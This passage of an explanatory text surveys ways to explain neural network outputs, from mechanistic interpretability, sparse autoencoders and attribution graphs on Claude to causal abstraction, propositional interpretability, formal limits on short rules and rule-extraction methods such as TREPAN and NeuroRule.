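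## The case for explaining outputs by internal mechanisms

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability think an explanation of an AI system's output should identify what inside the system caused it, whether or not the explanation reads like a rule or gives anyone a good reason to accept the output. In a lending decision, they would want to know how a factor counted against the applicant, which American lending rules let a bank leave out.

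This matters most to the engineer. She edited the image and learned that the painted crossing mattered, but she doesn't know whether the network has separate parts that respond to people and to crossings, or a single part that responds to both. If the parts are separate, she may be able to weaken one without harming the other. If they aren't, she will probably have to retrain the network on different pictures.

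### What counts as a mechanistic explanation

Ayonrinde and Jaburi define mechanistic interpretability by the kind of explanation it produces, which has to be model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable.

A model-level explanation concerns the network, not the software around it. A language model takes in text and returns a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. A chatbot adds at least a procedure for picking one of those tokens, and often a search engine or other tools. "It gave the wrong date because it found an old web page" explains the chatbot rather than the model. Reading a chain of thought doesn't provide a model-level explanation either. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that this restriction is a historical accident, since researchers could look for mechanisms in whole systems too.

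An ontic explanation refers only to things that exist. Someone might say that a pen fell off a desk because the aether pushed a bottle and the bottle pushed the pen. This explanation is causal, but it is not ontic because the aether does not exist. The analyst's rule about debts above 40 per cent of income would fail in the same way if nothing in the bank's network corresponded to that ratio.

A causal-mechanistic explanation traces an unbroken chain of causes. This excludes correlations, such as the one between shark attacks and ice cream sales, statements of purpose, such as "the heart exists to pump blood", and appeals to a law, such as "the rod expanded because all metals expand when heated". Hempel might have accepted the last of these, but it leaves out what happens inside the rod. Heat makes the atoms vibrate more vigorously, which increases the average distance between them, so the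 rod gets longer.

A falsifiable explanation makes predictions that could turn out to be wrong. If a bank says its network refused an applicant "because of complex interactions among her details", that explanation is compatible with almost any result. If the bank says instead that a particular group of nodes caused the refusal, someone could switch off those nodes and see whether the network still refuses her.

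None of the four conditions requires that a person be able to follow the explanation. Lee's file of several gigabytes, which records every operation behind a loan decision, seems to meet them all. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe such a record as a formal proof that the network gives this output for this input, but they don't think it is a good explanation, because it is neither concise nor illuminating. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines mechanistic interpretability more strictly, as translating a network's computations into algorithms that people can understand. So the definitions differ on mechanisms too complicated for anyone to follow, much as Erasmus and colleagues disagree with Páez about a full list of weights.

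How far researchers should simplify a mechanism depends on what the explanation is for. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that someone who needs a guarantee about a safety-critical system needs a more precise explanation than someone who only wants to monitor or steer it.

### The claim that networks already contain explanations

Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a network can only do well on new cases if training has built some of the regularities in the data into its internal structure. The computations that lead from an input to an output are then an implicit explanation of that output, which researchers can try to extract. They therefore disagree with the many people who treat a network as an oracle, whose predictions can be believed only because earlier ones came true.

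If they are right, an explanation has something to be right or wrong about besides the outputs. This is what separates mechanistic interpretability, in their opinion, from post hoc methods that produce a plausible story to match a network's behaviour. (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka do class it as post hoc, because researchers begin with a finished network.)

Ayonrinde and Jaburi support the claim with an argument that philosophers use to defend the truth of scientific theories. Satellite navigation relies on the theory of relativity, and it would be a miracle for it to work so well if the theory were badly wrong. Networks also make correct predictions about cases outside their training data, so their internal parts probably correspond to things in the world. Likewise, a researcher's explanation of a network is probably close to the truth if it correctly predicts the activity at every layer and the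 effects of interventions on the network.

The argument is weaker as evidence that a network has learned something true about the world. The network that told wolves from huskies could do well on pictures like those in its training set by detecting snow. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that networks sometimes memorise answers or rely on collections of faulty heuristics. But the case for looking inside doesn't depend on the network having learned anything true, because a network that responds to snow still has a mechanism, and finding that mechanism explains the network's answers.

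The argument is more useful when applied to explanations, but it doesn't always pick out just one. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) discusses two research teams whose explanations of the same model both seemed valid, although they proposed incompatible mechanisms. The paper suggests choosing between such explanations as scientists do, by asking which is simpler, which is harder to adjust when evidence contradicts it, and which predicts more that the team proposing it didn't already know.

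### Why single neurons are poor units

The obvious first step is to find out what each neuron, or node, responds to. This has had some success in vision networks, where researchers found neurons that detect curves and pass their results to later neurons that respond to more complex shapes. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka call a connected set of such neurons a circuit, and define it as the smallest part of the network that can perform a given task.

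Unfortunately, a typical neuron is polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated things. A likely reason is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept across many neurons that also help represent other concepts.

A small example shows how superposition can work. Suppose a network has only two numbers with which to represent three concepts, and uses these patterns:

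| Concept in the text | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| Basketball | 1 | 0 |
| Texas | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Tetracycline | −0.5 | −0.87 |

A later layer can measure how strongly a concept is present by multiplying the current numbers by the corresponding numbers in that concept's pattern and adding the results. If the text is about Texas, the Texas pattern gives (−0.5 × −0.5) + (0.87 × 0.87) ≈ 1, while the other two patterns each give about −0.5. If the layer then sets negative totals to zero, only the Texas total remains.

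This works as long as a text rarely mentions more than one of the concepts. If all three came up together, the patterns would add up to zero and the information would be lost. But few texts discuss basketball, Texas and tetracycline at once, so a network can save a lot of space this way.

The two numbers represent "Texas" only as a pair. The first number is also −0.5 for tetracycline, so someone who studied only that number would conclude that it responds to a strange mixture of things. Researchers call a pattern like this pair a feature. A real network has thousands of numbers and perhaps millions of features, so researchers need a program to find the features.

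### How a program finds features

One such program is a sparse autoencoder, a small extra network that learns to reproduce the activity at one point in the original network. The activity has to pass through a very wide middle layer in which nearly every unit must be zero. Because only a few units can be nonzero for each text, the program does best if each unit stands for a pattern that often occurs on its own.

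In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025), the philosopher David Chalmers describes the best-known result. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude language models, trained a sparse autoencoder on Claude 3 Sonnet. The autoencoder's middle layer had 34 million units, of which about 100 were active at a time. One unit responded to passages about the Golden Gate Bridge and to pictures of it. When the researchers amplified the corresponding pattern in Claude, it talked obsessively about the bridge. Other units seemed to stand for Rwanda, neuroscience or sadness. Just under half of the units were interpretable, although Claude itself did the interpreting.

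Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt three conditions from Jacqueline Harding for when a pattern in a network represents something. Suppose the engineer thinks a pattern in the car's network represents pedestrians. First, the pattern must carry information about them, so that she could tell from it whether one is there. Second, the network must use that information, so that removing it makes the network worse at spotting pedestrians. Third, the pattern must be able to misrepresent, so that inserting it while the camera shows an empty street makes the network more likely to report a pedestrian. A pattern that responds to crossings could meet the first condition without representing pedestrians, merely because the two tend to appear together. To test the other two conditions, she has to intervene on the network.

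Sparse autoencoders find features at one point in the network but are less helpful for tracing how one feature produces another. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda explain that a feature usually combines very many neurons, each with its own nonlinear function, so a circuit made of such features is either enormous or fails to separate its behavior on one input from its general behavior. They tried transcoders, which imitate a layer's computation rather than the activity at a single point.

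Language models mostly use two kinds of layer. Attention layers move information from one token's position to another's, and the layers between them, known as MLP layers, process the information at each position. A transcoder takes the input of an MLP layer, *x*, and learns to predict its output, *y*, in two steps:

*a* = *f*(*Ex*) and *ŷ* = *Da*

Here *a* lists how active each feature is, *E* and *D* are tables of weights, and *f* sets an activity to zero if it falls below a threshold. Training looks for weights that minimise

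|*ŷ* − *y*|² + *λ* × (penalty for active features)

The first part makes the transcoder accurate, and the second keeps most features at zero. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) uses a penalty for each feature that levels off as the feature becomes more active, so the total roughly counts the features in use. The number *λ* works like the penalty for each rule in CORELS.

Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic let each feature contribute to the output of its own MLP layer and every later one. They found that this greatly simplified the circuits. Their largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024, had 30 million features.

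A transcoder is a surrogate, so Rudin's dilemma might apply to it. Unlike the analyst's 40 per cent rule, though, it has to match what each layer computes and not just the final answer. That makes it more likely to follow the same steps as the original model but doesn't guarantee it, so the researchers treat whatever it suggests as a hypothesis and test it on the original model.

### From features to a graph

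To explain one output, Ameisen and colleagues build an attribution graph, which shows how the features active on a particular prompt affected one another and the answer. They run the prompt through the original model, then replace its MLP layers with the transcoder's features. The replacement is imperfect. With the best transcoder for a small test model, it gave the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts. They therefore add a correction wherever the two differ. They also copy and hold fixed the original's attention patterns, which determine how much information moves from one position to another. The resulting model gives exactly the same output as the original on this prompt.

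They then calculate how much each feature directly affected each later one. With the attention patterns fixed, these effects can be added together. If *a* is the activity of an earlier feature and *w* is the weight that connects it to a later one, the effect is *a* × *w*. Suppose a feature for Dallas has an activity of 4 and a weight of 0.5 to a feature for Texas. A feature for the word "state" has an activity of 3 and a weight of 0.2 to the same feature, and everything else contributes −0.4. The Texas feature then receives 2 + 0.6 − 0.4 = 2.2, mostly from Dallas. Unlike our lender's formula, this sum holds only for one prompt.

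Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of connections. A program removes the features and connections that contribute little to the output, directly or indirectly. This typically cuts the number of features by a factor of ten while reducing the amount of behaviour explained by only 20 per cent.

Hundreds of features may remain, and the researchers label each one by hand, based on the texts that activate it and the words it makes more likely. They also group features that do the same job. For example, a small model correctly abbreviated the name of an invented organisation, the National Digital Analytics Group. Three of its features responded to the word "digital" in different contexts, but only the word's first letter mattered for the abbreviation, so the researchers treated the three as one.

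The researchers label and group the features before running the experiments. These labels could reflect what they hope to find, so the experiments are an important check. The researchers change the activity of a group of features in the original model, often by setting it to a negative multiple of its normal value, and check whether the other features and the output respond as the graph predicts.

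### The capital of the state containing Dallas

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. They gave it an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin". A person would probably work this out in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. But Claude may have memorised the answer from similar sentences in training, which would produce the same output.

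The graph contained a group of features for Dallas, which activated a group for Texas. Another group responded to the word "capital" and activated features that make Claude more likely to name a capital. These and the Texas features together activated features for saying "Austin". The graph also contained a path from Dallas to Austin that bypassed Texas, which suggested that Claude had used both paths at once.

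Lindsey and colleagues then suppressed one group of features at a time in Claude itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features became less active but the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and Claude named the capitals of other states. Suppressing the features for "capital" weakened the features for naming a capital but barely affected the Texas features. When the researchers suppressed the features for naming a capital, Claude completed the sentence with something that wasn't a capital.

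These results fit the graph, but suppressing features might simply have disrupted Claude. A more demanding test was to replace Texas with something else and predict the new answer. Lindsey and colleagues ran a second prompt that mentioned Oakland instead of Dallas, and found the features that were active for California. When they ran the Dallas prompt again with the Texas features suppressed and the California ones activated, Claude answered "Sacramento".

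The prompt still said Dallas, and hardly anything in Claude's training could have linked Dallas with Sacramento. If Claude had only memorised that sentences about Dallas and capitals end in "Austin", replacing Texas with California should not have made it answer "Sacramento". Other replacements also worked, although places that aren't American states sometimes needed a stronger intervention.

The experiment is good evidence that the Texas features help cause the answer. It also gives the engineer's sort of explanation, which identifies parts that someone can change to get a predictable result. But it doesn't show how much of the answer came through Texas and how much through the shortcut. It also doesn't fully meet Machamer and colleagues' standard for a mechanism, because it doesn't explain how Claude looks up the state that Dallas is in.

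The mechanism also happens to read like a rule: "find the state, then name its capital". But the researchers found it by experiment and would have accepted a less tidy result. They traced Claude's method of adding two numbers in the same way, and it is very different from the one children learn.

The rule "Claude ends its second lines with a rhyme" would be true whether Claude planned the rhyme or looked for one only at the end of the line, so the rule could not show which happened. Claude's internal features can provide evidence. In one couplet, the first line ended in "grab it" and Claude ended the second with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line. Changing these features at the line break changed which final word was likely, but making the same change at other positions had no effect. Lindsey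 and colleagues found such signs of planning in about half of the poems they examined.

Because these graphs copied the attention patterns from the original model, they showed what information had moved between words but not why. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to explain the attention patterns as well. PyPI's *Attribution graphs and circuit tracing for language model interpretability* describes public software that researchers elsewhere can use to build and test such graphs if they have a transcoder for the model they want to study. But Anthropic's researchers said in March 2025 that the graphs had given them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

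### Causal abstraction

Replacing Texas with California is an informal version of a test that Atticus Geiger, Christopher Potts and Thomas Icard set out in their work on causal abstraction. The test determines whether a simple algorithm is a true high-level description of a network. Matching the network's outputs isn't enough, because each step of the algorithm must also correspond to some part of the network, so that changing the step and changing the part have the same effect.

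To check this, a researcher performs an interchange intervention. She runs the network on one input, called the base, but replaces the activity of the relevant part with the activity it had on another input, the source. She does the same with the algorithm, replacing the value of the corresponding step. The description passes for that pair of inputs if the two outputs agree:

*N*(*b*, with *h* set to *h*(*s*)) = *A*(*b*, with *Z* set to *Z*(*s*))

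In this formula, *N* is the network, *A* is the algorithm, *b* is the base, *s* is the source, *h* is the activity of the part, and *Z* is the value of the step.

Suppose the bank's network refuses everyone whose debts exceed 40 per cent of income. An analyst has found a part of the network that seems to hold the ratio of debt to income. A colleague thinks the part holds only the debts, and that the network combines them with income later. Both theories predict the same decision for every applicant.

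An interchange intervention can test whether the disputed part of the network holds the ratio of debt to income or only the debts. The base is an applicant who earns £50,000 and owes £15,000, a ratio of 30 per cent, so the network approves him. The source is an applicant who earns £20,000 and owes £10,000, a ratio of 50 per cent. The analyst runs the network on the base but replaces the disputed part's activity with its activity on the source. If that part holds the ratio, the network should act as if the ratio were 50 per cent and refuse the base applicant. If it holds only the debts, the network should act as if he owed £10,000 on an income of £50,000, a ratio of 20 per cent, and approve him.

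The model's output could match the algorithm's prediction by luck on a single pair, so researchers repeat the test on many pairs and report how often the two match. For the Dallas prompt, a thorough test would exchange many cities in many states and count how often the model named the capital that the two-step algorithm predicted.

This adds to explanatory faithfulness as Ayonrinde and Jaburi define it, which compares the values at each stage of the explanation with those in the network. A network might calculate the ratio but never use it. The values would match, but copying the ratio from one applicant to another would not change the decision, so the analyst would know that the network had reached the decision in some other way.

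The test only works on an algorithm that someone has already thought of. An attribution graph can suggest one, so the two methods are useful together.

### Training networks that are easier to take apart

All these methods are meant to untangle a network after training. In November 2025, researchers at OpenAI reported trying to prevent the tangle by training small language models in which most of the weights had to be zero. Each neuron then had only a few connections, so there were far fewer paths to trace.

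One task was to close quoted text in a computer program with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The researchers found a small circuit that detects the opening mark, identifies whether it is single or double, and copies that information to the place where the text ends. The circuit could do the task with the rest of the network switched off, and removing the circuit made the network fail.

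This is closer to Rudin's approach than the rest of mechanistic interpretability, because the researchers worked to make the model readable during training, not afterwards. But they didn't try to produce rules. The model is still a network whose circuits have to be found by experiment, and nobody could apply the whole of it by hand. It is also much smaller than the language models that people use, and completing a quotation is a far simpler task than judging a loan applicant's letters.

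### Reporting mechanisms as beliefs and goals

People may not learn what they most want to know from a list of active features. In Chalmers's example, a system in which the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active might be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even a complete statement can play different roles. If the bank's system represents that members of some group are often denied loans, it may treat this as a fact about the world or as a goal, and the difference would matter a great deal to a regulator.

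Chalmers therefore proposes that researchers report mechanisms in terms of propositional attitudes, an approach he calls propositional interpretability. A proposition is something that can be true or false, such as "the applicant will default", and an attitude is a stance towards it, such as believing it, wanting it, or giving it a probability of 10 per cent.

Chalmers's long-term aim is a thought log, a running list of a system's most important attitudes. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, then a judgement with 80 per cent confidence that a certain queen move would win, then the goal of making that move, and finally the move. Ideally, the log would also show which earlier attitudes led to later ones, and which internal parts were responsible for each. Chalmers expects the reasons to help ordinary people and the record of mechanisms to help scientists. He thinks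 the work could take decades.

Zerilli also wanted to explain networks by their beliefs, but he was content to infer those beliefs from behaviour, while Chalmers wants evidence from inside the network. Chalmers compares two philosophers who asked how we could work out what a stranger believes and wants if we started from nothing. Donald Davidson allowed the interpreter to use only the stranger's behaviour, whereas David Lewis allowed every physical fact about the stranger. Lewis treated this as an imaginary exercise, since nobody knows every fact about a person's brain. The exercise is more practical for a neural network, because researchers can record all of its activity and find out what it would do in other conditions.

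They would still need to know what makes a piece of activity count as, say, a belief that it is raining. Philosophers have no complete theory of this, but Chalmers notes that most theories appeal to information (what causes the activity), use (what the activity causes), or both. Roughly, a system wants something if it acts in ways that would bring that thing about if its beliefs were true. Information and use are close to two of the conditions that Ayonrinde and Jaburi set for representations.

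Researchers have already found something like beliefs in simple cases. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network to play the board game Othello, then trained small programs called probes to identify from its activity which squares held black or white pieces. When they altered the activity so that a black piece appeared to be white, the network made moves that suited a white piece. Jiahai Feng and colleagues built probes that detect names and countries in a language model's activity and match them to recover statements such as "Greg lives in Italy". But researchers must decide in advance what a probe should detect, and it isn't obvious how to build one for goals or probabilities. Sparse autoencoders can find features that nobody expected, but Chalmers thinks they are better suited to finding concepts than whole propositions.

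Chalmers answers the objection that networks have no minds, and so no beliefs, by saying that the project can use a less demanding notion of belief. In a clear sense, a thermostat represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has the goal of reaching 70, and we can find that description useful without settling whether the thermostat has a mind.

Chalmers also argues that talk of goals adds something even if the network's algorithm already predicts everything it does. The algorithm may be too complicated for people to understand, and they could use it to predict an action without learning why the system performed it. He doesn't claim that attitudes provide the only good explanation, or always the best one. Ayonrinde and Jaburi agree that his approach may be useful, but they place it outside mechanistic interpretability because it isn't causal-mechanistic. That seems right for a log that only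 lists attitudes. If the log also identified the parts responsible for each attitude and explained how they produced the next one, it would be hard to deny that it described a mechanism.

Describing a network as having beliefs carries a greater risk, because it suggests an orderliness that the network may lack. A person who believes that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris can use that belief whether asked about the tower or about Paris. Kevin Meng and colleagues located the activity that leads one language model to say the tower is in Paris, and edited the model to say "Rome" instead. It then advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome, as if it had acquired a new belief. But Chalmers reports that when such a model completes a sentence about a tower in Rome, it doesn't name the Eiffel Tower. Someone relying on a log entry that says "believes that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome" would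 predict the travel advice correctly but the completed sentence wrongly. A description of the mechanism could avoid that error.

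## Does a short rule that matches a neural network exist?

The analyst's rule, "refuse if debts exceed 40 per cent of income", matched the bank network's answer in 950 of 1,000 past decisions. A slightly longer rule might match all 1,000, but whether one exists depends on the network. Much of the disagreement over human-readable rules depends on whether such rules usually exist. If they do, people can predict an AI system's outputs without looking inside it. Otherwise, anyone who insists on a short rule will get one that sometimes predicts the wrong output.

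### A counting argument

Suppose the analyst uses ten conditions, each picked from a list of 1,000 candidates such as "has missed a payment". She can pick them in 1,000¹⁰ ways, or about 2¹⁰⁰, so her ten conditions carry about 100 bits of information. Deciding how to combine them adds a few more bits. Her rules can therefore describe at most about 2¹⁰⁰ different ways of deciding applications.

Suppose an application consists of 20 yes-or-no answers. About a million different applications are possible, and a model could approve or refuse each one independently. In general, *N* possible inputs allow 2ᴺ possible models, which here is about 2 to the power of a million. There are far fewer rules of ten conditions, so almost none of the possible models matches one.

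Allowing a rule to make some mistakes hardly helps. For any given rule, at most about 2 to the power of 0.29*N* models differ from it on 5 per cent of inputs or fewer. All of the analyst's rules together therefore match at most 2 to the power of about 300,000 models this closely, which is still a negligible share.

But the bank's network is unusual among the 2ᴺ models. Most of them are effectively random, so their output on one application doesn't help predict their output on the next, and no training program could learn such a model from examples. A network that does well on new applicants must have learned some regularity.

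An exception can still have a description too long to read. Consider a network with a million weights that classifies black-and-white pictures of 28 by 28 pixels. There are 2⁷⁸⁴ such pictures, so a list of a random classifier's answers would take 2⁷⁸⁴ bits. The network's weights, at 16 bits each, take only 16 million bits. The network is far simpler than the random classifier, but its weights still take 160,000 times as many bits as a rule with ten conditions. Counting alone can't establish whether a much shorter description of the same network exists.

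Whether a short rule exists also depends on which conditions the rule can use. In Hinton's pedestrian example, a rule about things people recognise could be far shorter than one about pixels.

### What the formal limits establish

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, develops this kind of argument into a theory of how long an explanation has to be. He treats an explanation of a model *f* as a second function *g* that approximates *f*. The length of the explanation is the Kolmogorov complexity of *g*, written *K*(*g*), which is the number of bits in the shortest computer program that computes *g*.

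His central theorem is that if *g* is significantly simpler than *f*, the two must give different outputs for at least one input. Otherwise, the program for *g* would also compute *f*, so *f* would be just as simple.

This rules out less than it seems to, because the one input might be an application that nobody will ever submit. We also can't learn from the theorem how complex any particular network is. If the bank's network computed exactly the analyst's rule, *K*(*f*) would be tiny, even with a million weights in the network. And no program can calculate *K* for every function.

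*Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?* (Sarkar, 2022) argues that explanations must lose more detail as models grow, because people can take in only so much. This is true of a record of the weights, but not necessarily of an explanation of the outputs, because a larger network doesn't always compute a more complicated function.

Rao concludes that no regulatory framework can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations people can understand, and negligible error. This follows if "negligible" means no mistakes on any input. But a regulator might accept a rule that was wrong about one applicant in a million, and the theorem doesn't exclude such a rule.

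Rao also tries to show how large the error must be. He claims that any explanation of a random yes-or-no function will be wrong for at least a quarter of inputs if it is noticeably shorter than a full table of answers. As stated, this is too strong, because a program could store the answers for 60 per cent of inputs, answer "no" to the rest, and be wrong for only about 20 per cent. His proof works for programs up to about 18 per cent of the table's length, which is far longer than anyone could read. However, it applies to random functions, and trained networks are not random.

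His results on smooth functions come closer to real models. Suppose a model has *d* features, each between 0 and 1, and its output never changes faster than some rate *L*. Then an explanation with an error of at most *δ* needs a length of no more than roughly

(*L*/*δ*)ᵈ × log(*L*/*δ*)

Rao gets this by dividing the possible inputs into small boxes and storing one output for each. With *L* = 1 and an error of 0.1, two features require 64 boxes, but ten require about a trillion.

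A table of that size always works, so it sets an upper limit, but a much shorter explanation may work too. For example, a credit score that adds up ten weighted features is smooth and fits on one line. Rao also claims that any explanation of *k* bits must have an error at least proportional to *L*/2^(*k*/*d*). He states this lower limit for every smooth function, but it can't hold for all of them, because a model that gives everyone the same score is smooth and has a very short explanation with no error. The limit holds at most for the hardest smooth functions.

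One of his results is more encouraging for real data, which rarely fill the whole space of possible inputs. Almost every random arrangement of pixels looks like static, for example, and only a tiny fraction look like photographs. If data with 1,000 features lie close to a surface of only 10 dimensions, the exponent in the formula falls from 1,000 to 10. But as we have just seen, even ten dimensions can take a trillion boxes.

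These bounds show that no method can find a short, accurate rule for every function. They don't settle whether one exists for a particular trained network, so people have to find out by experimenting on the networks they use.

### The cost of finding and checking a rule

Even if a short rule exists, people may not be able to find it or confirm that it is right. A rule holds for a network if every input that meets its conditions gets the output it predicts. One exception refutes the rule, but confirming it requires showing that there are no exceptions.

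Wurm (2025), in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, proves that checking whether a rule matches a network without exception is co-NP-complete for common kinds of network. Roughly, a computer can quickly check an exception once someone has found it, but no known method can quickly confirm for every network that there are no exceptions, and most computer scientists doubt that one could exist.

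In the proof, Wurm turns a logic puzzle with many yes-or-no variables into a network whose output reaches 1 only if the puzzle has a solution. The rule "the output is always below 1" is then true exactly when the puzzle has no solution. A program that could quickly check rules for any network could therefore quickly determine whether any such puzzle has a solution, and decades of research have produced no fast method for that.

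Trained networks may be easier to check than networks built to encode puzzles. The difficulty comes from nodes that turn negative totals into zero. If we know which of these nodes are active, the network reduces to a linear formula, which a computer can check quickly. But a network with just 48 such nodes has up to 2⁴⁸, or about 281 trillion, combinations of active and inactive nodes. Many of these will never occur, and a good program can skip large groups of them, but it isn't guaranteed to finish in time. Wurm adds that checking whether a set of rules is consistent, or whether it covers every input, is at least as hard.

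The applicant might settle for a rule that covers only her own case. One such rule is a sufficient reason, a set of features whose current values guarantee the output whatever values the other features take. Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025) prove in *Explain Yourself, Briefly!* that finding the smallest sufficient reason is intractable for neural networks in general, and so is finding one even reasonably close to that size.

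A readable model doesn't entirely avoid this problem. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) reports that finding the smallest sufficient reason is intractable even for decision trees, although a computer can quickly find the fewest features that must change to reverse a tree's output. A bank with a large decision tree may therefore find it easier to tell the applicant what to change than to give her the smallest sufficient reason for the refusal.

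The same paper proves that a computer can efficiently find a set of features, none of them unnecessary, that is usually enough to determine a network's outputs, on average across a dataset. Finding such a set for a single output is intractable. But a set of important features is not a rule, because it doesn't specify which values lead to which output.

### How programs extract rules

In practice, programs search for rules that are good enough, without a guarantee. *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks* (Odense and d'Avila Garcez, 2020) distinguishes programs that use a network's weights from those that use only its behaviour.

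A well-known program of the second type is TREPAN, which Craven and Shavlik (1996) introduced in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*. It builds a decision tree by querying the network. An ordinary tree-building program soon runs out of data. If it starts with 1,000 applications and each question in the tree splits them in half, only about eight are left on each branch after seven questions. TREPAN generates more applications that fit the branch it is working on, runs them through the network, and uses the resulting decisions to choose the next question. It can repeat this as often as needed because the network produces a decision for any application.

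Each question in the tree can have the form "are at least *M* of these *N* conditions true?" For example, one question might be whether at least two of these are true: the applicant's debts exceed 40 per cent of her income, her credit history is shorter than three years, and she has missed a payment. This form suits neural networks because a node also adds up evidence and activates when the total is high enough. But it can make a rule look simpler than it is. A question that requires at least 5 of 13 conditions fits on a few lines but covers 1,287 different sets of five.

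Odense and d'Avila Garcez searched for such rules layer by layer in small image networks, so their study tests whether rules can describe a network's steps as well as its outputs. In the inner layers, they often found no rule that was both simple and accurate. They suggest that many nodes each had too little influence to appear in a rule, but had a significant effect together. The last layer was much easier to describe with rules. In a network that recognised handwritten digits, simple rules matched its outputs 98.7 per cent of the time, and rules that used as few as 3 of the 128 nodes feeding into that layer often matched them more than 99 per cent of the time.

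These figures are less impressive than they sound. A rule for detecting whether a picture shows a 7 can be right about 90 per cent of the time by always giving the answer no. The conditions also refer to nodes, so a person who reads "if nodes 12, 40 and 97 are active, report a 7" doesn't learn what in the picture mattered. In one network, whose inner layers were trained by a different method, no last-layer rule of any length was accurate.

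A further experiment shows that such rules can match a network without doing the same thing. Odense and d'Avila Garcez altered 1,000 images so that the network misclassified all of them. When they replaced its last layer with rules, 376 of the answers were right. The rules may be a better classifier, but they failed to predict the network's output on those 376 images.

Other programs look for a rule that covers one output and similar cases. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) call such a rule an anchor. If the bank refused our applicant, the program would build a rule by adding conditions that she meets, one at a time, and test each version on many altered applications. It might stop at "debts above 40 per cent of income and a credit history under three years" if the network refused at least 95 per cent of the altered applications that met both conditions.

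The guarantee depends on how the program alters the other features. Bassan and colleagues tested anchors on a language model that classified film reviews as positive or negative. On average, an anchor contained about 1 per cent of a review's words. When they replaced the remaining words at random, the anchor was enough to keep the output the same for 89 per cent of reviews. When they blanked out the words instead, that fell to 40 per cent.

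They also trained language models to pick out sufficient reasons for their own outputs. These reasons held up at least 95 per cent of the time in the kind of test the models were trained for, but they contained between 29 and 54 per cent of the text's words. A stronger penalty on length might have made them shorter but less reliable. A reason that includes a third or half of a text is hardly a short rule, and it applies only to that text.

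### NeuroRule

*NeuroRule* (Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen, 2026) is the most direct recent attempt to turn whole networks into short rules. Its program starts with 100 sets of rules and improves them over 200 generations, in a process modelled on evolution. It scores each set by how often the set's answers match the network's. The program is more likely to combine sets that score well with others, and it makes random changes to the results, such as altering a threshold or deleting a rule.

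Each condition in a rule compares a feature with a fixed value or with another feature. Each rule has a weight, and if several rules apply to the same patient, the prediction is the outcome with the largest total weight. A default rule covers patients to whom no other rule applies.

Kodavanti and colleagues tried this on datasets for breast cancer, heart disease and diabetes. The rule sets averaged between 39 and 197 conditions when the program optimized only for matching the network. Optimizing for brevity as well reduced the average to between 1.5 and 13.9 conditions, and the shorter rule sets were often at least as accurate.

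They trained each network on patients whose measurements fell in the middle of the range, then tested it on similar patients and on patients with extreme values. These are the average results over ten runs when the middle group contained 90 per cent of the data:

| Dataset | Network, middle group | Short rules, middle group | Network, extreme values | Short rules, extreme values | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
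| Breast cancer | 97.9% | 96.1% | 88.7% | 93.7% | 1.9 |
| Heart disease | 88.0% | 86.8% | 74.4% | 83.1% | 6.5 |
| Diabetes | 72.6% | 71.6% | 69.7% | 70.7% | 13.9 |

This is good evidence that short rules can do these tasks, but much weaker evidence that the rules match the networks. The percentages appear to measure how often each model gave the right diagnosis, and Kodavanti and colleagues don't report how often the rules and the network agreed.

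We can use the error rates in the table to limit how often the network and the rules could have disagreed, because two models disagree about a yes-or-no question only when exactly one of them is right. In the middle group for breast cancer, the network was wrong about 2.1 per cent of patients and the rules about 3.9 per cent, so they disagreed about at most 6 per cent. For diabetes, the error rates were 27.4 and 28.4 per cent, so the disagreement could be anywhere from 1 per cent, if their mistakes overlapped as much as possible, to 55.8 per cent, if they were never wrong about the same patient.

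We can sometimes be sure that the match was poor for patients with extreme values. When the middle group contained 80 per cent of the breast cancer data, the network was right about 75.9 per cent of the remaining patients and the short rules about 92.5 per cent, so the network and the rules must have disagreed about at least 16 per cent of those patients. Kodavanti and colleagues reasonably take the rules' higher accuracy as a sign that they generalise better. But a patient who asked why the network had diagnosed her could easily have received an explanation of a diagnosis it didn't make. The result supports Rudin's proposal to replace the network more than it supports using rules to explain it.

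The program also evolved short rules directly from the patients' records, without using the network, and these rules were about as accurate. This suggests that the tasks were simple enough for short rules, as Rudin's work on Rashomon sets would lead us to expect, rather than that the networks had to be simple enough for short rules to match.

The networks were also very small. Each had two hidden layers, with 32 and 16 nodes, so a network with 20 input features would have fewer than 1,200 weights, not counting the added constants. The features were measurements that already meant something to doctors. Kodavanti and colleagues conclude that black-box AI systems "can, in fact, be made explainable", but they leave images and language for future work.

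They also ran the program on randomly generated patients, labelled with the network's diagnoses, instead of the original data. The resulting rules were usually less accurate on real patients. On one version of the breast cancer test, accuracy fell from 89.9 to 82.4 per cent. They think the network gave unreliable answers for combinations of measurements that were rare in its training data, and that the rules copied those answers. So a rule that matches a network on every possible input may have to be longer than one that matches it on the inputs people care about.

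### When researchers found the computation itself

Researchers have worked out how a few networks reach their answers, so we can compare each network's method with the shortest rule that matches its outputs.

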